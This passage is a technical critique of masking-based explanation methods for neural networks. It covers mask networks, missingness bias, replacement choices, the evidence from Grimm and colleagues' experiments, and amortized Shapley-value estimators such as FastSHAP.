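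Their own argument is that people expect an explanation to show how F learned to use features as evidence. They imagine training BERT, a language model, to classify single words as positive or negative, then explaining each answer by replacing the word with BERT's special mask token. Each explanation compares F's output on the word with its output on the mask token. The sentiment data never contain that token, so F can't have learned from them what to output for it. That output depends largely on the network's starting weights and training settings, so two networks that learned the same thing from the data could get different explanations.

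I think this is right, but such masks still correctly describe how F responds to the mixed inputs. They become misleading when someone reads them as a description of what F learned.

Some replacements produce inputs that are further from F's training data than others. Hase and colleagues hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens in two text datasets and recorded the drop in accuracy. Accuracy dropped least when they used the mask token or blocked the network's attention to the hidden tokens. With fills from a language model, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower than with the best option, which is surprising after the work on images. This may reflect a flaw in the test more than in the fills. Replacing "dull" with "great" can leave a sentence realistic but change its correct label, so lower accuracy need not mean that the input was strange.

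Transformers allow something close to real removal. Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, which processes a picture as a set of patches, and left out the hidden patches. As more patches were removed, the transformer kept its original prediction for much longer than the convolutional network did, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. This method works only for networks that take their input in such pieces.

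### Training on masked inputs

If masked inputs differ too much from F's training data, one can train F on masked inputs as well. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every training example, with the same label and only 5% to 50% of the tokens visible. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets, while accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points. Jain and colleagues likewise found that training with half of the patches blacked out reduced the convolutional network's bias.

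However, these weights are no longer F's. Hase and colleagues raise this problem when they criticise the usual objection, but it also applies to their own remedy. In one of their tests, they removed the tokens that an explanation marked as important and measured how far the network's confidence fell. With the same search method, the fall was up to 24 points smaller for networks that had trained on masked text. They take this as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores, which is plausible. The difference also means that an explanation of the retrained network can't be used to explain the original. The remedy is sound if people will use the retrained network from then on, but it doesn't help to audit a network that is already in use.

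Instead of retraining F, Sridhar and colleagues add a small linear layer after its class scores and train only that layer to turn the scores for a masked input into F's prediction for the full input. For ten classes, the layer has 110 parameters. On medical images, text and tables, it often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did. They measure this bias by how much masking changes the overall share of predictions for each class, so a low value doesn't prove that the corrected network uses the visible features properly. However, its accuracy on masked inputs also improved. The resulting explanation applies to F plus the correction, which is at least closer to F than a retrained network is.

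### Three ways to mask during training

Random masking during training leaves open which features to hide, and how many. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, let the network learn this. Their network outputs a prediction along with a mask, then runs again on the masked input. Training rewards correct predictions, small masks, and agreement between the two runs. They compare three schemes for the hidden values:

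- *Baseline masking* uses fixed values, such as zeros.
- *Probabilistic masking* draws the values at random from a chosen distribution.
- *Robust masking* searches for the values that damage the prediction most, within a set distance of the originals.

They trained a separate network with each scheme on handwritten digits and tested it under the same scheme:

| Scheme | Pixels kept | Predictions preserved | Change in accuracy (points) |
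| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline (zeros) | 23.69% | 96.52% | −1.26 |
| Probabilistic (uniform) | 0.65% | 99.11% | +0.36 |
| Robust | 1.42% | 99.28% | +0.15 |

The percentages of pixels kept correspond to about 186, 5 and 11 of the 784 pixels. Bassan and colleagues suggest that zeros did worst because a fixed replacement pushes the inputs furthest from the training data. There are two reasons for caution about the tiny masks. Robust masking let each hidden pixel change by at most 0.12, so if brightness runs from 0 to 1, a "hidden" digit is still easy to read. Five pixels among random noise can hardly show a digit's shape, but this network learned its masks and predictions together, so the choice of pixels may itself indicate the digit.

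Whether the visible pixels are sufficient for a prediction can depend heavily on what replaces the hidden ones. In a test of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search on a network with ordinary training, the masks kept about 40% of the pixels. They preserved 97.56% of predictions under robust masking and 94.11% when random values replaced the hidden pixels, but only 16.72% when zeros did.

Zeros don't always force the network to keep the most input, and on text the order reversed. For film reviews, the network trained with the mask token kept about 29% of the tokens, while the one trained with random tokens kept about 50%. Bassan and colleagues attribute this to random tokens, which can push the prediction towards another class. The network then has to keep longer phrases, such as "wandering off the tv", to classify a review as negative.

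## What the first mask network showed, and what its experiments prove

Grimm and colleagues trained mask networks for classifiers of handwritten digits, photographs and news articles. The first version of their paper also covered frames from the video game Pong, which the current version leaves out. An appendix to the current version has per-example masks for artificial pictures of tanks in forests.

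Most of their results are masks printed next to the inputs. In three of the five experiments, they also changed the input and recorded what F did with it:

| Data | Task of F | Type of mask | Replacement | β | Direct test of F |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits | Name the digit | Mask network | Training images | 5 | Accuracy at each position |
| Photographs | Name the object | Mask network | Training images | 5 or 7 | None |
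| News articles | Name the topic | Mask network | Zeros | 50 | None |
| Pong frames | Reproduce the frame | Mask network | Training images | 0.0005 | Extra paddles |
| Tanks | Tank or no tank | Per-example | Training images | 1 | Tanks without clouds |

The paper gives two values of β for the photographs, 5 in one sentence and 7 in another.

### The grid behind the digits

In the first experiment, Grimm and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 12 by 12 pixels and placed each one at a random position in a black 28 by 28 image. The masks kept a blob of pixels around the digit, which moved with it, and a grid of pixels across the background, which looked the same in every mask.

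They concluded that F works in two phases. It uses the grid to detect that a digit is present, then focuses on the region containing it to identify the digit. If so, F should do worse on digits in places the grid doesn't cover. They shrank the digits further, to 7 by 7 pixels, to fit them into such places, and mapped F's accuracy for digits centred at each pixel. Accuracy fell off near the edges of the image, where the grid was faintest.

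The two phases are hard to reconcile with F's design. F has only three layers. The first two slide filters across the image and together turn each window of 10 by 10 pixels into 20 numbers. The last layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up over all the windows to give a score for each digit. A window's contribution to the score depends only on the pixels inside it, so F can't detect a digit in one window and then give the other windows less weight.

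The replacement may explain the grid more simply. As in the earlier example of a 7 and a 3, a mask may keep black background pixels to stop the replacement's own digit from showing. F adds up evidence from every window, so a second digit affects its output even when the first is clearly visible. But the mask network's only input is the original image, which doesn't show where the replacement's digit will be, so the network has to protect the whole background in the same way every time.

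A sparse grid may be the mask that protects against the second digit while adding the least to the loss. Suppose the second digit lowers the probability of the right answer from almost 1 to 0.5, which raises the cross-entropy by about 0.69. With β = 5, keeping every pixel would add 5 to the loss, while keeping one pixel in nine adds only about 0.56. If one in nine is enough to make the second digit unrecognisable, the grid lowers the total loss.

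On this account, F may respond just as strongly to the pixels between the grid points as to the grid points themselves. The regular spacing could come from F's filters, which move two positions at a time in both layers. Schulz and colleagues traced the grid in their own masks to layers that skip positions. One could test this by training F with filters that move one position at a time and seeing whether the grid changes. One could also compare how strongly F responds to the same small white mark on a grid point and between grid points.

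The accuracy map doesn't settle whether there is a detection phase, because we would expect poor accuracy near the edges either way. A pixel at the centre of the image lies inside the 12 by 12 training digit's box in 144 of the 289 possible positions, and a corner pixel in only one, so F had much less chance to learn from pixels near the edges. Also, 228 of the 484 possible positions for the small 7 by 7 digits put the digit's centre closer to an edge than the centre of any training digit could be.

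The frequency of digits at each position in the training data would also make the grid fade near the edges. Other digits rarely appear there, so the mask network gains little by protecting those pixels. Both maps could reflect the training data without either explaining the other.

### The empty corner

To support their interpretation, Grimm and colleagues made a second dataset in which no digit appeared in the bottom-right 12 by 12 pixels, and trained a new classifier and a new mask network on it. The new mask had no grid in that corner, and the classifier's accuracy dropped on digits placed there. They take this as a sign that masks can be used to predict where a classifier is likely to fail.

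The missing grid is much weaker evidence than it looks, for a reason the paper doesn't discuss. Every pixel in the empty corner is black in both the input and every training image, so it always equals its replacement. As with any such component, only the size term of the loss affects its mask value. With β = 5 and 784 pixels, each fully kept pixel adds about 0.0064 to the loss, so keeping the whole corner would add about 0.92 without lowering any other term.

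Training therefore pushes the mask towards 0 in the corner, whatever F is. Each output of the mask network also has its own weights in the last layer, so what the network learns about other pixels doesn't have to keep the corner values high.

The mask would also be empty in the corner for a classifier that has no trouble there. One example is a network that applies the same filters everywhere and averages their responses over the whole image before choosing a digit. It would probably read a digit in the corner about as well as one in the middle, even without having seen one there. Anyone who took the empty corner as a warning would wrongly predict that this network would fail. The mask would be just as empty there for a classifier that changed its answer whenever a single corner pixel turned white.

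The drop in accuracy, by contrast, is good evidence that this classifier fails on digits in the corner, because it was measured by showing F digits there. F probably fails because its last layer has separate weights for each window of the image. The windows inside the corner were always black during training, so F could not learn how their contents differ between a 3 and a 7. The mask wasn't needed to find this out, because a map of which pixels ever change in the training data would have had the same empty corner.

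A better test would take the replacements from the original dataset, where digits can appear anywhere, so that white strokes would sometimes appear in the corner and the mask could affect the output. Even then, a kept pixel would show only that F reacts to changes there, not that it can recognize a digit there, since the untrained weights could change the scores in any direction.

### A mask that never moves

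The same reasoning applies to Pong, a tennis game in which two paddles move up and down at either side of the screen. Grimm and colleagues collected 3.2 million frames from a player that moved at random. F was an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a code and then reconstructs the input from that code, so its output was a whole image.

The mask hardly changed from frame to frame. It kept the areas where the ball and paddles often appear, and marked the paddles' columns almost evenly from top to bottom. Grimm and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder stores the pixel values in the columns where paddles are likely to be, rather than tracking where the paddles are.

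But a network that simply copied its input would get nearly the same mask. Suppose F(x) = x, and D is the squared difference averaged over the pixels. For each pixel, let v be the average squared difference between its value and the replacement's. The pixel's share of the loss is proportional to

(1 − m)² × v + β × m

This is smallest at m = 1 − β/(2v), or at m = 0 if that formula gives a negative number. A pixel that never changes has v = 0, so its mask value is 0.

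Now take a pixel in a paddle's column, and suppose that the paddle covers it in 10% of frames and differs from the background by 0.5 in brightness. With β = 0.0005, the best values are:

| Pixel in this frame | v | Best m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never changes in any frame | 0 | 0 |
| Paddle's column, no paddle on it now | 0.025 | 0.99 |
| Paddle's column, paddle on it now | 0.225 | 0.999 |

The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 would be invisible in a picture, so the mask would look fixed, with even columns, even though a copying network neither tracks paddles nor stores columns. The fixed mask therefore mainly shows which pixels vary in the frames. It is consistent with Grimm and colleagues' account of the autoencoder, but also with other ways of reproducing the image.

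In a more informative follow-up test, they added a second copy of the player's paddle to the frame, which never happens in the game. The autoencoder reconstructed both paddles when they were in the same column. When the copy was elsewhere, the reconstruction failed, often showing something like a ball in place of the extra paddle. This rules out plain copying, which would have reproduced the paddle everywhere. It also counts against a code that records one position for each paddle, because such a code can't represent two paddles in the same column.

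It is still unclear what "storing columns" means. All six layers of the autoencoder apply the same filters across the whole image, and the three layers that produce the code move their filters two positions at a time. Away from the image's borders, shifting a paddle sideways by eight pixels should therefore shift its reconstruction by eight pixels. The autoencoder might then reconstruct an extra paddle well in several columns, spaced eight pixels apart. The borders may prevent this, since each value in the code depends on a window 29 pixels wide and the frame is only 64 pixels wide. Testing the extra paddle in every column would show whether they do. The paper gives example reconstructions but no error rates by position.

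### Legs, antlers and masts

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel color images in ten classes. F had six convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. The mask network produced one value per pixel and applied it to all three color channels.

Masks for pictures of the same class highlighted similar parts, such as birds' tail feathers and ships' hulls and masts. Masks for horses and deer were very similar around the legs but differed around the head, where the deer masks seemed to include antlers. Grimm and colleagues infer that F has learned a standard picture of each class and uses it to confirm its classification. They add that the masks can show how F combines parts, such as the legs, which both animals share, and the head or antlers, which distinguish them.

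This is plausible, but the masks could also look like this because the mask network learned one template per class. The standard picture would then be in the mask network, and F might use quite different details in each photograph. Templates are easier to learn on CIFAR-10 because its objects are typically near the centre of the image, so a rough horse shape covers part of most horses.

One way to tell would be to swap masks between pictures. If one deer's mask preserves F's output on a second deer as well as the second deer's own mask does, the details of the individual picture add little. Per-example masks would also help, because each is found using only one picture, so its shape can't come from the others. If these masks also repeatedly showed antlers, that would be better evidence that F relies on antlers.

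Neither check tests the claim about combining parts. Testing it would require changing the pictures, for instance by covering a deer's antlers and seeing whether F changes its answer to "horse". The paper has no such test for the photographs, so its claims about legs and antlers remain interpretations of pictures.

Grimm and colleagues also made per-example masks for Inception, a much larger classifier with 1,000 classes. These masks had richer patterns of contours than the CIFAR-10 masks. The researchers attributed the difference to larger images and more classes. But they had also changed the replacement from other training images to random colors, so some of the contours might be artefacts like those Chang and colleagues found in masks made with random colors.

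### Words that are not in the article

The text experiment used the 20 Newsgroups dataset, which has 18,821 messages on 20 topics. F was a simple network that ignored word order. It took a message's word counts, represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, averaged these lists over all the words in the message, and passed the average through two more layers to choose a topic. The mask network had one output for every word in the vocabulary.

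Grimm and colleagues print the 15 words with the highest importance for two articles, one about Apple hardware and one about Christianity. They note that these words tend to be either in the article or closely associated with its topic. But only 5 words on the Apple list are in the article, as noted earlier, and the other list has even fewer:

| Article | Top words that appear in it | Top words that don't |
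| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple hardware | 5: mac, drive, computer, drives, use | 10, including disk, memory, boot |
| Christianity | 4: christians, will, heaven, the marker for rare words | 11: clh, jesus, this, church, interested, lord, christian, answer, find, worship, light |

When masked features are replaced with zeros, keeping a word that isn't in the article can't affect F's output, just as keeping a pixel in the empty corner can't. Of the 30 words, 21 are absent from the article they are supposed to explain, so they had no effect on how F classified it. The words "god", "faith", "hell" and "angels" all appear in the article on Christianity, but none is in its top 15.

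The useless mask values went to 0 in the empty corner but stayed high here. The corner is black in every image, so keeping it never helps to preserve the output. However, "jesus" appears in other religious articles, where keeping it probably does help. To do better, the mask network would have to keep "jesus" in those articles and hide it in this one. Its first layer compresses the whole vocabulary into 100 numbers, which makes it hard to record exactly which words an article contains. It is much easier to record that the article is about religion, and then keep the words that usually matter for that topic.

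This fits both the class template suggested earlier and Grimm and colleagues' suspicion that the mask network had too little capacity. The two printed lists come from different topics, so they can't confirm a template. Printing the lists for two articles on the same topic would test for one. If the lists are nearly identical, the mask network has learned a template, and its masks have the fault called encoding.

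In the two per-example masks that the paper prints for news articles, 12 of the top 15 words appear in the article. The comparison is imperfect because these masks used counts from other articles as replacements, but that change should have brought in more absent words, like "bike" and "sale" in the earlier example, not fewer. These masks therefore also suggest that the mask network itself is the most likely cause of the absent words in its lists.

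This particular fault can easily be fixed after training by setting the mask to 0 for every word that isn't in the article. F's output on the mixed input stays the same and the size term gets smaller, so the loss can only improve. The remaining words would at least be candidates for an explanation of this article. The original list may still be interesting as a summary of the topic, but that use needs a different test, such as hiding those words in every article on the topic and measuring how much F's outputs change.

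Grimm and colleagues suggest that the marker for rare words occurs often in religious articles because they mention many people and places from scripture that are rare elsewhere in the dataset. Counting markers per topic would test this without any mask. But the mask might keep the marker only because hiding it would change F's averaging step, even if F learned nothing about scripture from the marker. F divides by the number of words left, so if 30 of an article's 100 words are rare and the mask hides them all, each remaining word counts for 100/70, or about 1.4 times as much as before.

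The paper also justifies using zeros here by saying that they make the masks more "visually appealing". The zeros do keep words from other topics out of the lists, but looking good doesn't make a list of plausible words more likely to be right.

### Clouds and tanks

The tank experiment comes from an old and probably untrue story about the military. Researchers train a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs of forests, and it does well on their test pictures but no better than chance on other pictures. All the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

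Grimm and colleagues built an artificial version, with trees, clouds and tanks placed at random. Clouds appeared only in pictures with a tank. A simple convolutional network trained on these pictures was highly accurate on test pictures of the same kind but failed to detect tanks when there were no clouds. The mask they print gives high importance to the cloud and none to the area with the tank.

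This is the most convincing of the masks because it agrees with a separate test of F. The mask alone would have shown only that the cloud was enough for F to answer "tank". F could also have recognised the tank itself, and a mask trained with a reward for hiding would still have hidden the tank as redundant. F's failure on cloudless pictures shows that it could not rely on the tank alone.

However, the experiment provides no evidence about mask networks, because it used per-example masks. One mask also can't show that F uses clouds in every picture. The researchers knew what to expect because they had planted the shortcut, but someone auditing an unfamiliar classifier would have to compare masks from many pictures.

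A control network of the same kind, trained on pictures where clouds were equally common with and without tanks, would have made the result stronger. Its masks should mark the tank and leave out the cloud. Without this comparison, we can't rule out that the method favors clouds for some other reason, such as their size. Later researchers used planted shortcuts like this one to test explanation methods more systematically.

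Printed masks for pictures without a tank would also have been useful. F's output for these pictures depends on the absence of clouds. Some replacements contain clouds, so a good mask would have to keep parts of the clear sky to prevent a replacement from adding a cloud there. Someone expecting the mask to outline an object might take this for a mistake, but it would correctly show what F's output depends on.

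### What the experiments leave out

In the digit, Pong and tank experiments, the best evidence about F comes from changing the input in ways that never occurred in the training data. The masks can still help in choosing which change to try. For instance, the even columns in the Pong mask led naturally to the test with a second paddle. But that test would have been just as informative if someone had thought of it by looking at the game.

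The paper's header places it at the ICLR 2018 machine learning conference, but neither ICLR (2018) nor ML Anthology's *ICLR 2018* (2018) lists it. The paper has no baselines. For the digits and Pong, the most useful baseline would be a map of how much each pixel varies in the training data. The mask would have to predict F's failures better than this map does to show that it had picked up something about F. For the news articles, the baseline could be a list of the words most typical of each topic, which takes only counting. If the mask network's list is no better at picking the words that change F's output, training the network gained nothing.

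The experiments also don't measure faithfulness. The simplest measure would be the percentage of inputs for which F gives the same answer after masking, compared with the percentage for random masks that keep the same number of components. This would be easy to compute, since training already runs F on every mixed input, and it would at least show whether the masks do what they were trained to do. Without it, we can't tell whether the details missing from a mask are ones that F doesn't need or ones that the mask network failed to learn.

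Grimm and colleagues don't report repeating any experiment with different starting weights. Training several mask networks for the same F would show how much of a mask depends on chance in its training. If the grid moved each time the mask network was retrained, with F unchanged, its exact position could hardly be where F looks for digits. Training several classifiers on the same digits would show whether the grid is typical of such classifiers or peculiar to one.

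## Later networks trained to explain any input

Grimm and colleagues showed their masks but did not evaluate them quantitatively. Other groups that trained networks to explain F reported scores, such as how often a mask locates the object in a photograph or how accurate F remains after masking. These scores measure different things, and a mask can do well on some of them while revealing little about F.

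### A mask for a chosen class

The mask network of Dabkowski and Gal takes a photograph and the name of a class, and outputs a mask for that class. Its loss has four terms:

loss = 10 × roughness + 0.001 × mean(m) − log p(kept) + 5 × p(rest)^0.3

Roughness is the smoothness penalty described earlier. The probability F gives the class is p(kept) when F receives only the part of the input that the mask keeps, and p(rest) when it receives only the part the mask hides.

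To satisfy the last two terms, a region must be both sufficient and destroying, so the mask has to cover every seal in the earlier photograph. The masks therefore tend to cover whole objects, which makes them easy to read but hides how small a part of the object would be sufficient for F.

Because of the power of 0.3, removing even the remaining traces of the class still lowers the last term substantially. When p(rest) falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the term falls from 1.26 to 0.63. Without the power, it would fall only from 0.05 to 0.005.

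With the stated weight, the area term adds at most 0.001 to the loss, because mean(m) can't exceed 1. A mask that keeps the entire picture would therefore be close to optimal. The printed masks keep much less of the picture, which suggests that Dabkowski and Gal scaled the term differently in practice. Anyone repeating the experiment will probably need to search for working weights.

The mask network is a U-Net, a design that shrinks a picture to a coarse grid of features and then enlarges it again in steps, bringing back finer detail at each step. For the shrinking half, Dabkowski and Gal used ResNet-50, an image classifier that had already learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They left its weights fixed. At the coarsest level, each class has its own learned list of numbers, the class selector, which damps the positions whose features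 don't match:

new features = features × σ(features · class selector)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The remaining layers sharpen the outline.

The network learned to use the class selector because of the 30% of false classes described earlier, for which only the area term counts. It left a cat out of the mask when the chosen class was "desk", and produced an empty mask for "Irish setter" when the picture contained no setter.

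F plays no part in training on these examples, where the class is false, because the area term doesn't involve it. The mask network learns from the labels to give an absent class an empty mask, whatever F outputs for the picture. If F mistakes a wolf for a husky and someone requests the "husky" mask to find out why, training will have pushed the mask network towards an empty mask. The loss of Grimm and colleagues avoids this problem because it uses no labels.

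### Why finding the object is not faithfulness

Dabkowski and Gal mainly measured localisation. They gave the mask network the correct class, drew the tightest box around all mask values above 0.5, and compared it with boxes people had drawn around the object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with a human-drawn box was more than half of the total area the two covered together.

The error was 36.7% when F was a ResNet-50, and 36.9% and 39.8% for two older image classifiers, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Fong and Vedaldi's per-example masks had an error of 43.1% for GoogLeNet. A network trained on human-drawn boxes reached 34.3%, so the mask network did well for a method trained without them.

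However, a rectangle in the centre of the picture, covering half its area, had an error of only 46.3% in finding the object, even though it depends on neither the picture's content nor F. It beat two published explanation methods, which had errors of 48.1% and 57.8%, because many ImageNet photographs have one large object in the centre.

A faithful mask can also fail the test, and usually would for the classifier that recognises polar bears by the snow. This may have happened with AlexNet. Its masks were somewhat larger, and Dabkowski and Gal suggest that AlexNet, a weaker classifier, needs more of the surroundings. If they are right, the masks correctly showed what AlexNet uses and scored worse as a result.

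The mask network could also outline a dog even if F relied on the grass, because half of it is pretrained to recognise ImageNet objects. Dabkowski and Gal trained another mask network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and again got masks in which a person could recognise the object. Pretraining therefore isn't the only source of clear outlines, but clear outlines still aren't evidence that F uses what is inside them.

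Their second measure does involve F. They cropped the picture to the tightest rectangle around the mask, enlarged the crop to F's usual input size, and computed log(a) − log(p), where a is the rectangle's share of the picture (counted as at least 0.05) and p is the probability F assigns to the class. Lower scores are better. With GoogLeNet, the masks scored 0.318, human boxes 0.284, the central rectangle 0.645 and the whole picture 1.366. Halving the area alone lowers the score by 0.69, which accounts for nearly all of the central rectangle's advantage over the whole picture. The rectangle also includes pixels that the mask would hide, so this measure tests the mask's location more than its shape.

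### Film reviews and molecules

*Explanatory Masks for Neural Network Interpretability* (Phillips, Goh and Hodas, 2019) applied the idea to three kinds of data. Its mask network usually receives features that F has computed and outputs one weight for each pixel, word or character. Multiplying the input by these weights gives the masked input. The loss rewards accurate predictions from the masked input and penalises the mask, with a different penalty for each task.

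| Data | What the mask network receives | F's original score | Score with masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | The 256 numbers from which F chooses a class | 94.04% accuracy | Not reported |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | F's internal state at every word | 84.7% accuracy | 81.8% accuracy |
| Molecules (ESOL) | The molecule's formula, written as text | Error of 0.846 | Error of 0.831 |

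The drop of 2.9 points amounts to about 725 more mistakes on the 25,000 test reviews. The paper doesn't report how much of each review the masks hid, so it's hard to judge whether this is a lot. A mask that kept every word would have left accuracy at 84.7%.

For molecules, F had to predict how well each one dissolves in water, and its error fell slightly, by 0.015, with the masks. The masks may have helped F by hiding distracting characters. But the dataset has only 1,128 molecules, so the difference may be chance. Alternatively, the mask network may have done part of the predicting, since it has 20 layers and its last step can output weights above 1, which amplify characters instead of hiding them. In that case, the masks would be correcting F's mistakes and would no longer describe F.

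Phillips and colleagues also checked the masks against chemistry. Oxygen and nitrogen tend to make molecules soluble, while carbon and halogens such as chlorine tend to make them less soluble. By their measure, the three most heavily weighted characters matched the expected atoms with 88% accuracy. But the paper gives no random baseline, and characters picked at random would often match for the insoluble molecules, because carbon is the most common atom in most molecules of this kind.

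In one positive review, the mask gave a high weight to "harrison", from the actor Harrison Ford's name. This suggests that F may treat his name as praise, which would be a shortcut. Replacing the name with another actor's would test this.

### Masks computed from F's own layers

The mask network for photographs in that paper receives only the numbers that F uses to compute its final classification. The class is nearly determined by that stage, which can lead to hindsight bias and makes it easy for the mask to reveal the class. De Cao and colleagues include the stage of F from which the mask network takes its input as part of the explanation.

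Their method, DiffMask, takes F's hidden states, the lists of numbers that F computes for each token at each layer. At each layer, a small classifier uses the states up to that layer to decide whether to keep each token. A single decision to drop a token is enough to hide it. If the first two classifiers keep a token and the third drops it, the token stays in the mask for the first two layers and disappears at the third. The explanation therefore shows whether a token is necessary and, if so, how far into F it remains necessary.

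DiffMask keeps as few tokens as possible while holding the change in F's output to a set limit. A token counts as kept unless its mask value is exactly 0, so lowering the value from 0.3 to 0.2 doesn't change the count and provides no gradient for training. De Cao and colleagues therefore draw each mask value at random from a distribution that can produce exact zeros, using probabilities set by the mask network. The expected count changes smoothly with these probabilities. Exact zeros matter because F might still be able to use information from a token with a mask value of 0.01. After training, a token's score is the probability that its mask value is not zero.

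The same list of numbers replaces every hidden token in every text, so it can't carry the answer for a particular text. It is trained together with the mask network to disturb F's output as little as possible. As a result, a token that would matter if hidden tokens were replaced with zeros may look unnecessary here.

The counting task, in which F determines whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s, is a rare case where the correct explanation is known. F's first layer processes each digit separately, together with the question, and its second layer processes the results in order. De Cao and colleagues limited the first layer's output to two numbers per digit so that they could plot it. In the plot, the digits named in the question were clearly separate from the others. The first layer must therefore act as a filter and the second must count, so a correct explanation gives equal importance to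 the states of every 8 and 1 and none to the rest.

They measured each method's average distance from this answer, where 0 means a perfect match:

| Method | Distance |
| --- | --- |
| DiffMask | 0.00 |
| Per-example noise masks of Schulz and colleagues | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, which averages gradients between a reference input and the real one | 0.27 |
| Exact search for the smallest sufficient input | 0.27 |

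This is much better evidence than agreement with human labels, which De Cao and colleagues reject as a test of faithfulness because people can't see what F relies on. But the task suits DiffMask unusually well. Every 8 has the same state after the first layer, so a mask network that scores each position from its state must keep all the 8s or none. The exact search is also correct by its own criterion, since a single 8 is sufficient.

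On real text, De Cao and colleagues hid 46.3% of the tokens in film reviews, and a BERT classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) went from 37.9% to 38.3%. But F1 compares the classifier's answers with the correct labels, so the classifier could change its answer on many reviews without changing the score. Over five training runs with different random seeds, the token scores had a standard deviation of only 0.05.

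In De Cao and colleagues' question-answering experiments, masks from the higher layers hid more than 95% of the tokens, yet the share of answers that BERT kept unchanged was almost always above 90%. When BERT's original answer was wrong, the masks still kept the words of the correct answer in about 60% of cases. They suggest that the correct answer was still one of BERT's candidates.

### Importance scores instead of masks

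Some networks output an importance score for each feature instead of a mask, usually the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Suppose every feature starts hidden and the features are revealed one at a time, with F's output changing as each one appears. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between F's output with everything visible and its output with everything hidden.

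Suppose F's output is 1 when it recognises an object and 0 otherwise, and the picture has two features, A and B:

| What F needs | Smallest sufficient mask | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either A or B (two seals) | Keeps one of them | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Both A and B (two bicycle wheels) | Keeps both | 0.5 and 0.5 |

For the seals, whichever feature appears first raises the output to 1, and the second adds nothing. For the wheels, the output rises only when the second feature appears. Each feature comes first half the time, so all four Shapley values are 0.5. Shapley values credit the redundant seal feature that a mask would hide, but unlike the mask, they can't show whether F needs one feature or both.

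Computing exact Shapley values requires F's output for every subset of the features, and a picture divided into 196 patches has about 10^59 subsets. KernelSHAP, a standard method, estimates the values for one input from a random sample of subsets.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train a network to output the values directly. It takes a picture and returns 196 scores for each class. For a randomly chosen set S of visible patches, the loss is

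(output with S visible − output with nothing visible − sum of the scores in S)²

This does not require computing any Shapley values. In the seal example, showing A alone or B alone raises the output by 1, so the network learns a score of 1 for each. These scores add up to 2, but the real total is 1. FastSHAP corrects this by spreading the difference equally over the features, which gives each a score of 0.5. In the bicycle example, the network learns a score of 0 for both features, and the same correction adds 0.5 to each.

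For photographs, Jethani and colleagues left out this correction, so the raw scores aren't guaranteed to equal Shapley values. The omission didn't affect the tests on photographs, because they used only the order of the patches, and adding the same amount to every patch doesn't change that order.

To estimate F's output with only S visible, they train a surrogate, a second network that receives the masked input and learns to predict F's output on the full input. Much like the generative fills described earlier, the surrogate approximates F's average output over all the inputs that share the visible part, and it can give credit to a feature that F doesn't use. FastSHAP also works with other ways of replacing the hidden features.

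FastSHAP has one clear advantage over the mask networks because its training uses F's outputs but not F's gradients. F can therefore be a set of decision trees or a model that returns only its outputs.

Jethani and colleagues could check the scores on four tabular datasets, including census records, by running KernelSHAP until it converged. Methods that estimate the values separately for each input needed about 200 to 2,000 evaluations of F to match the accuracy of one pass through the trained network.

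For photographs, they hid or revealed the highest-scoring patches first and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same. Hiding patches changed the class soonest with FastSHAP. When patches were revealed, KernelSHAP with the same surrogate did better than FastSHAP, with an average agreement of 0.86 against 0.78 on CIFAR-10. The predictions came from another imitation of F, so the tests measure F's behavior only indirectly.

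### Why rough training targets are enough

One can also train a network on Shapley values computed in advance, but accurate values take a lot of computation. *Stochastic Amortization* (Covert, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that one can instead use very noisy estimates that take little computation, provided they are right on average.

Suppose a patch's true value is 0.3 and the estimates come out as 0.1 or 0.5 equally often. If the network outputs g, its average squared error is

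½(g − 0.1)² + ½(g − 0.5)² = (g − 0.3)² + 0.04

The noise adds 0.04 to the average loss whatever the network outputs, so the best output is still 0.3, though training is slower and less stable. Bias, however, changes the best output. If the estimates are 0.2 or 0.6, the best output is 0.4, and no amount of data will correct the error. In the experiments, a biased estimator gave poor results.

Each picture has only one noisy estimate, so the network has to average across similar pictures. If it memorised the estimate for every training picture, it would reproduce the noise. As with mask networks, it therefore helps that the network can't fit each example perfectly.

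Covert and colleagues trained a network on KernelSHAP estimates from as few as 512 subsets per picture, and its outputs were much closer to the true values than the estimates it had learned from. When trained on better estimates, the network was about as accurate as KernelSHAP run on 10,000 to 40,000 subsets, over ten times as many as the training estimates used. For the same amount of computation, the method was about as accurate as FastSHAP, and its loss is simpler. The gains were smaller for LIME, whose scores are harder to predict because their scale varies from one picture to the next.

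### When training pays for itself

Let T be the time needed to train the network, c the time for one explanation by a separate method, and a the time for one explanation by the trained network. Training pays for itself after

N = T / (c − a)

explanations. Jethani and colleagues report all three times for photographs. On CIFAR-10, training took 694 minutes, after which 1,000 explanations took 0.04 minutes. KernelSHAP needed 454 minutes for the same 1,000. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training took only 146 minutes. These times give the following break-even points:

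| Alternative to FastSHAP | Pictures needed, CIFAR-10 | Pictures needed, Imagenette |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KernelSHAP | 1,530 | 135 |
| KernelSHAP with the same surrogate | 720 | 125 |
| Integrated gradients | 800,000 | 170,000 |
| Grad-CAM, another gradient method | 2,000,000 | 560,000 |

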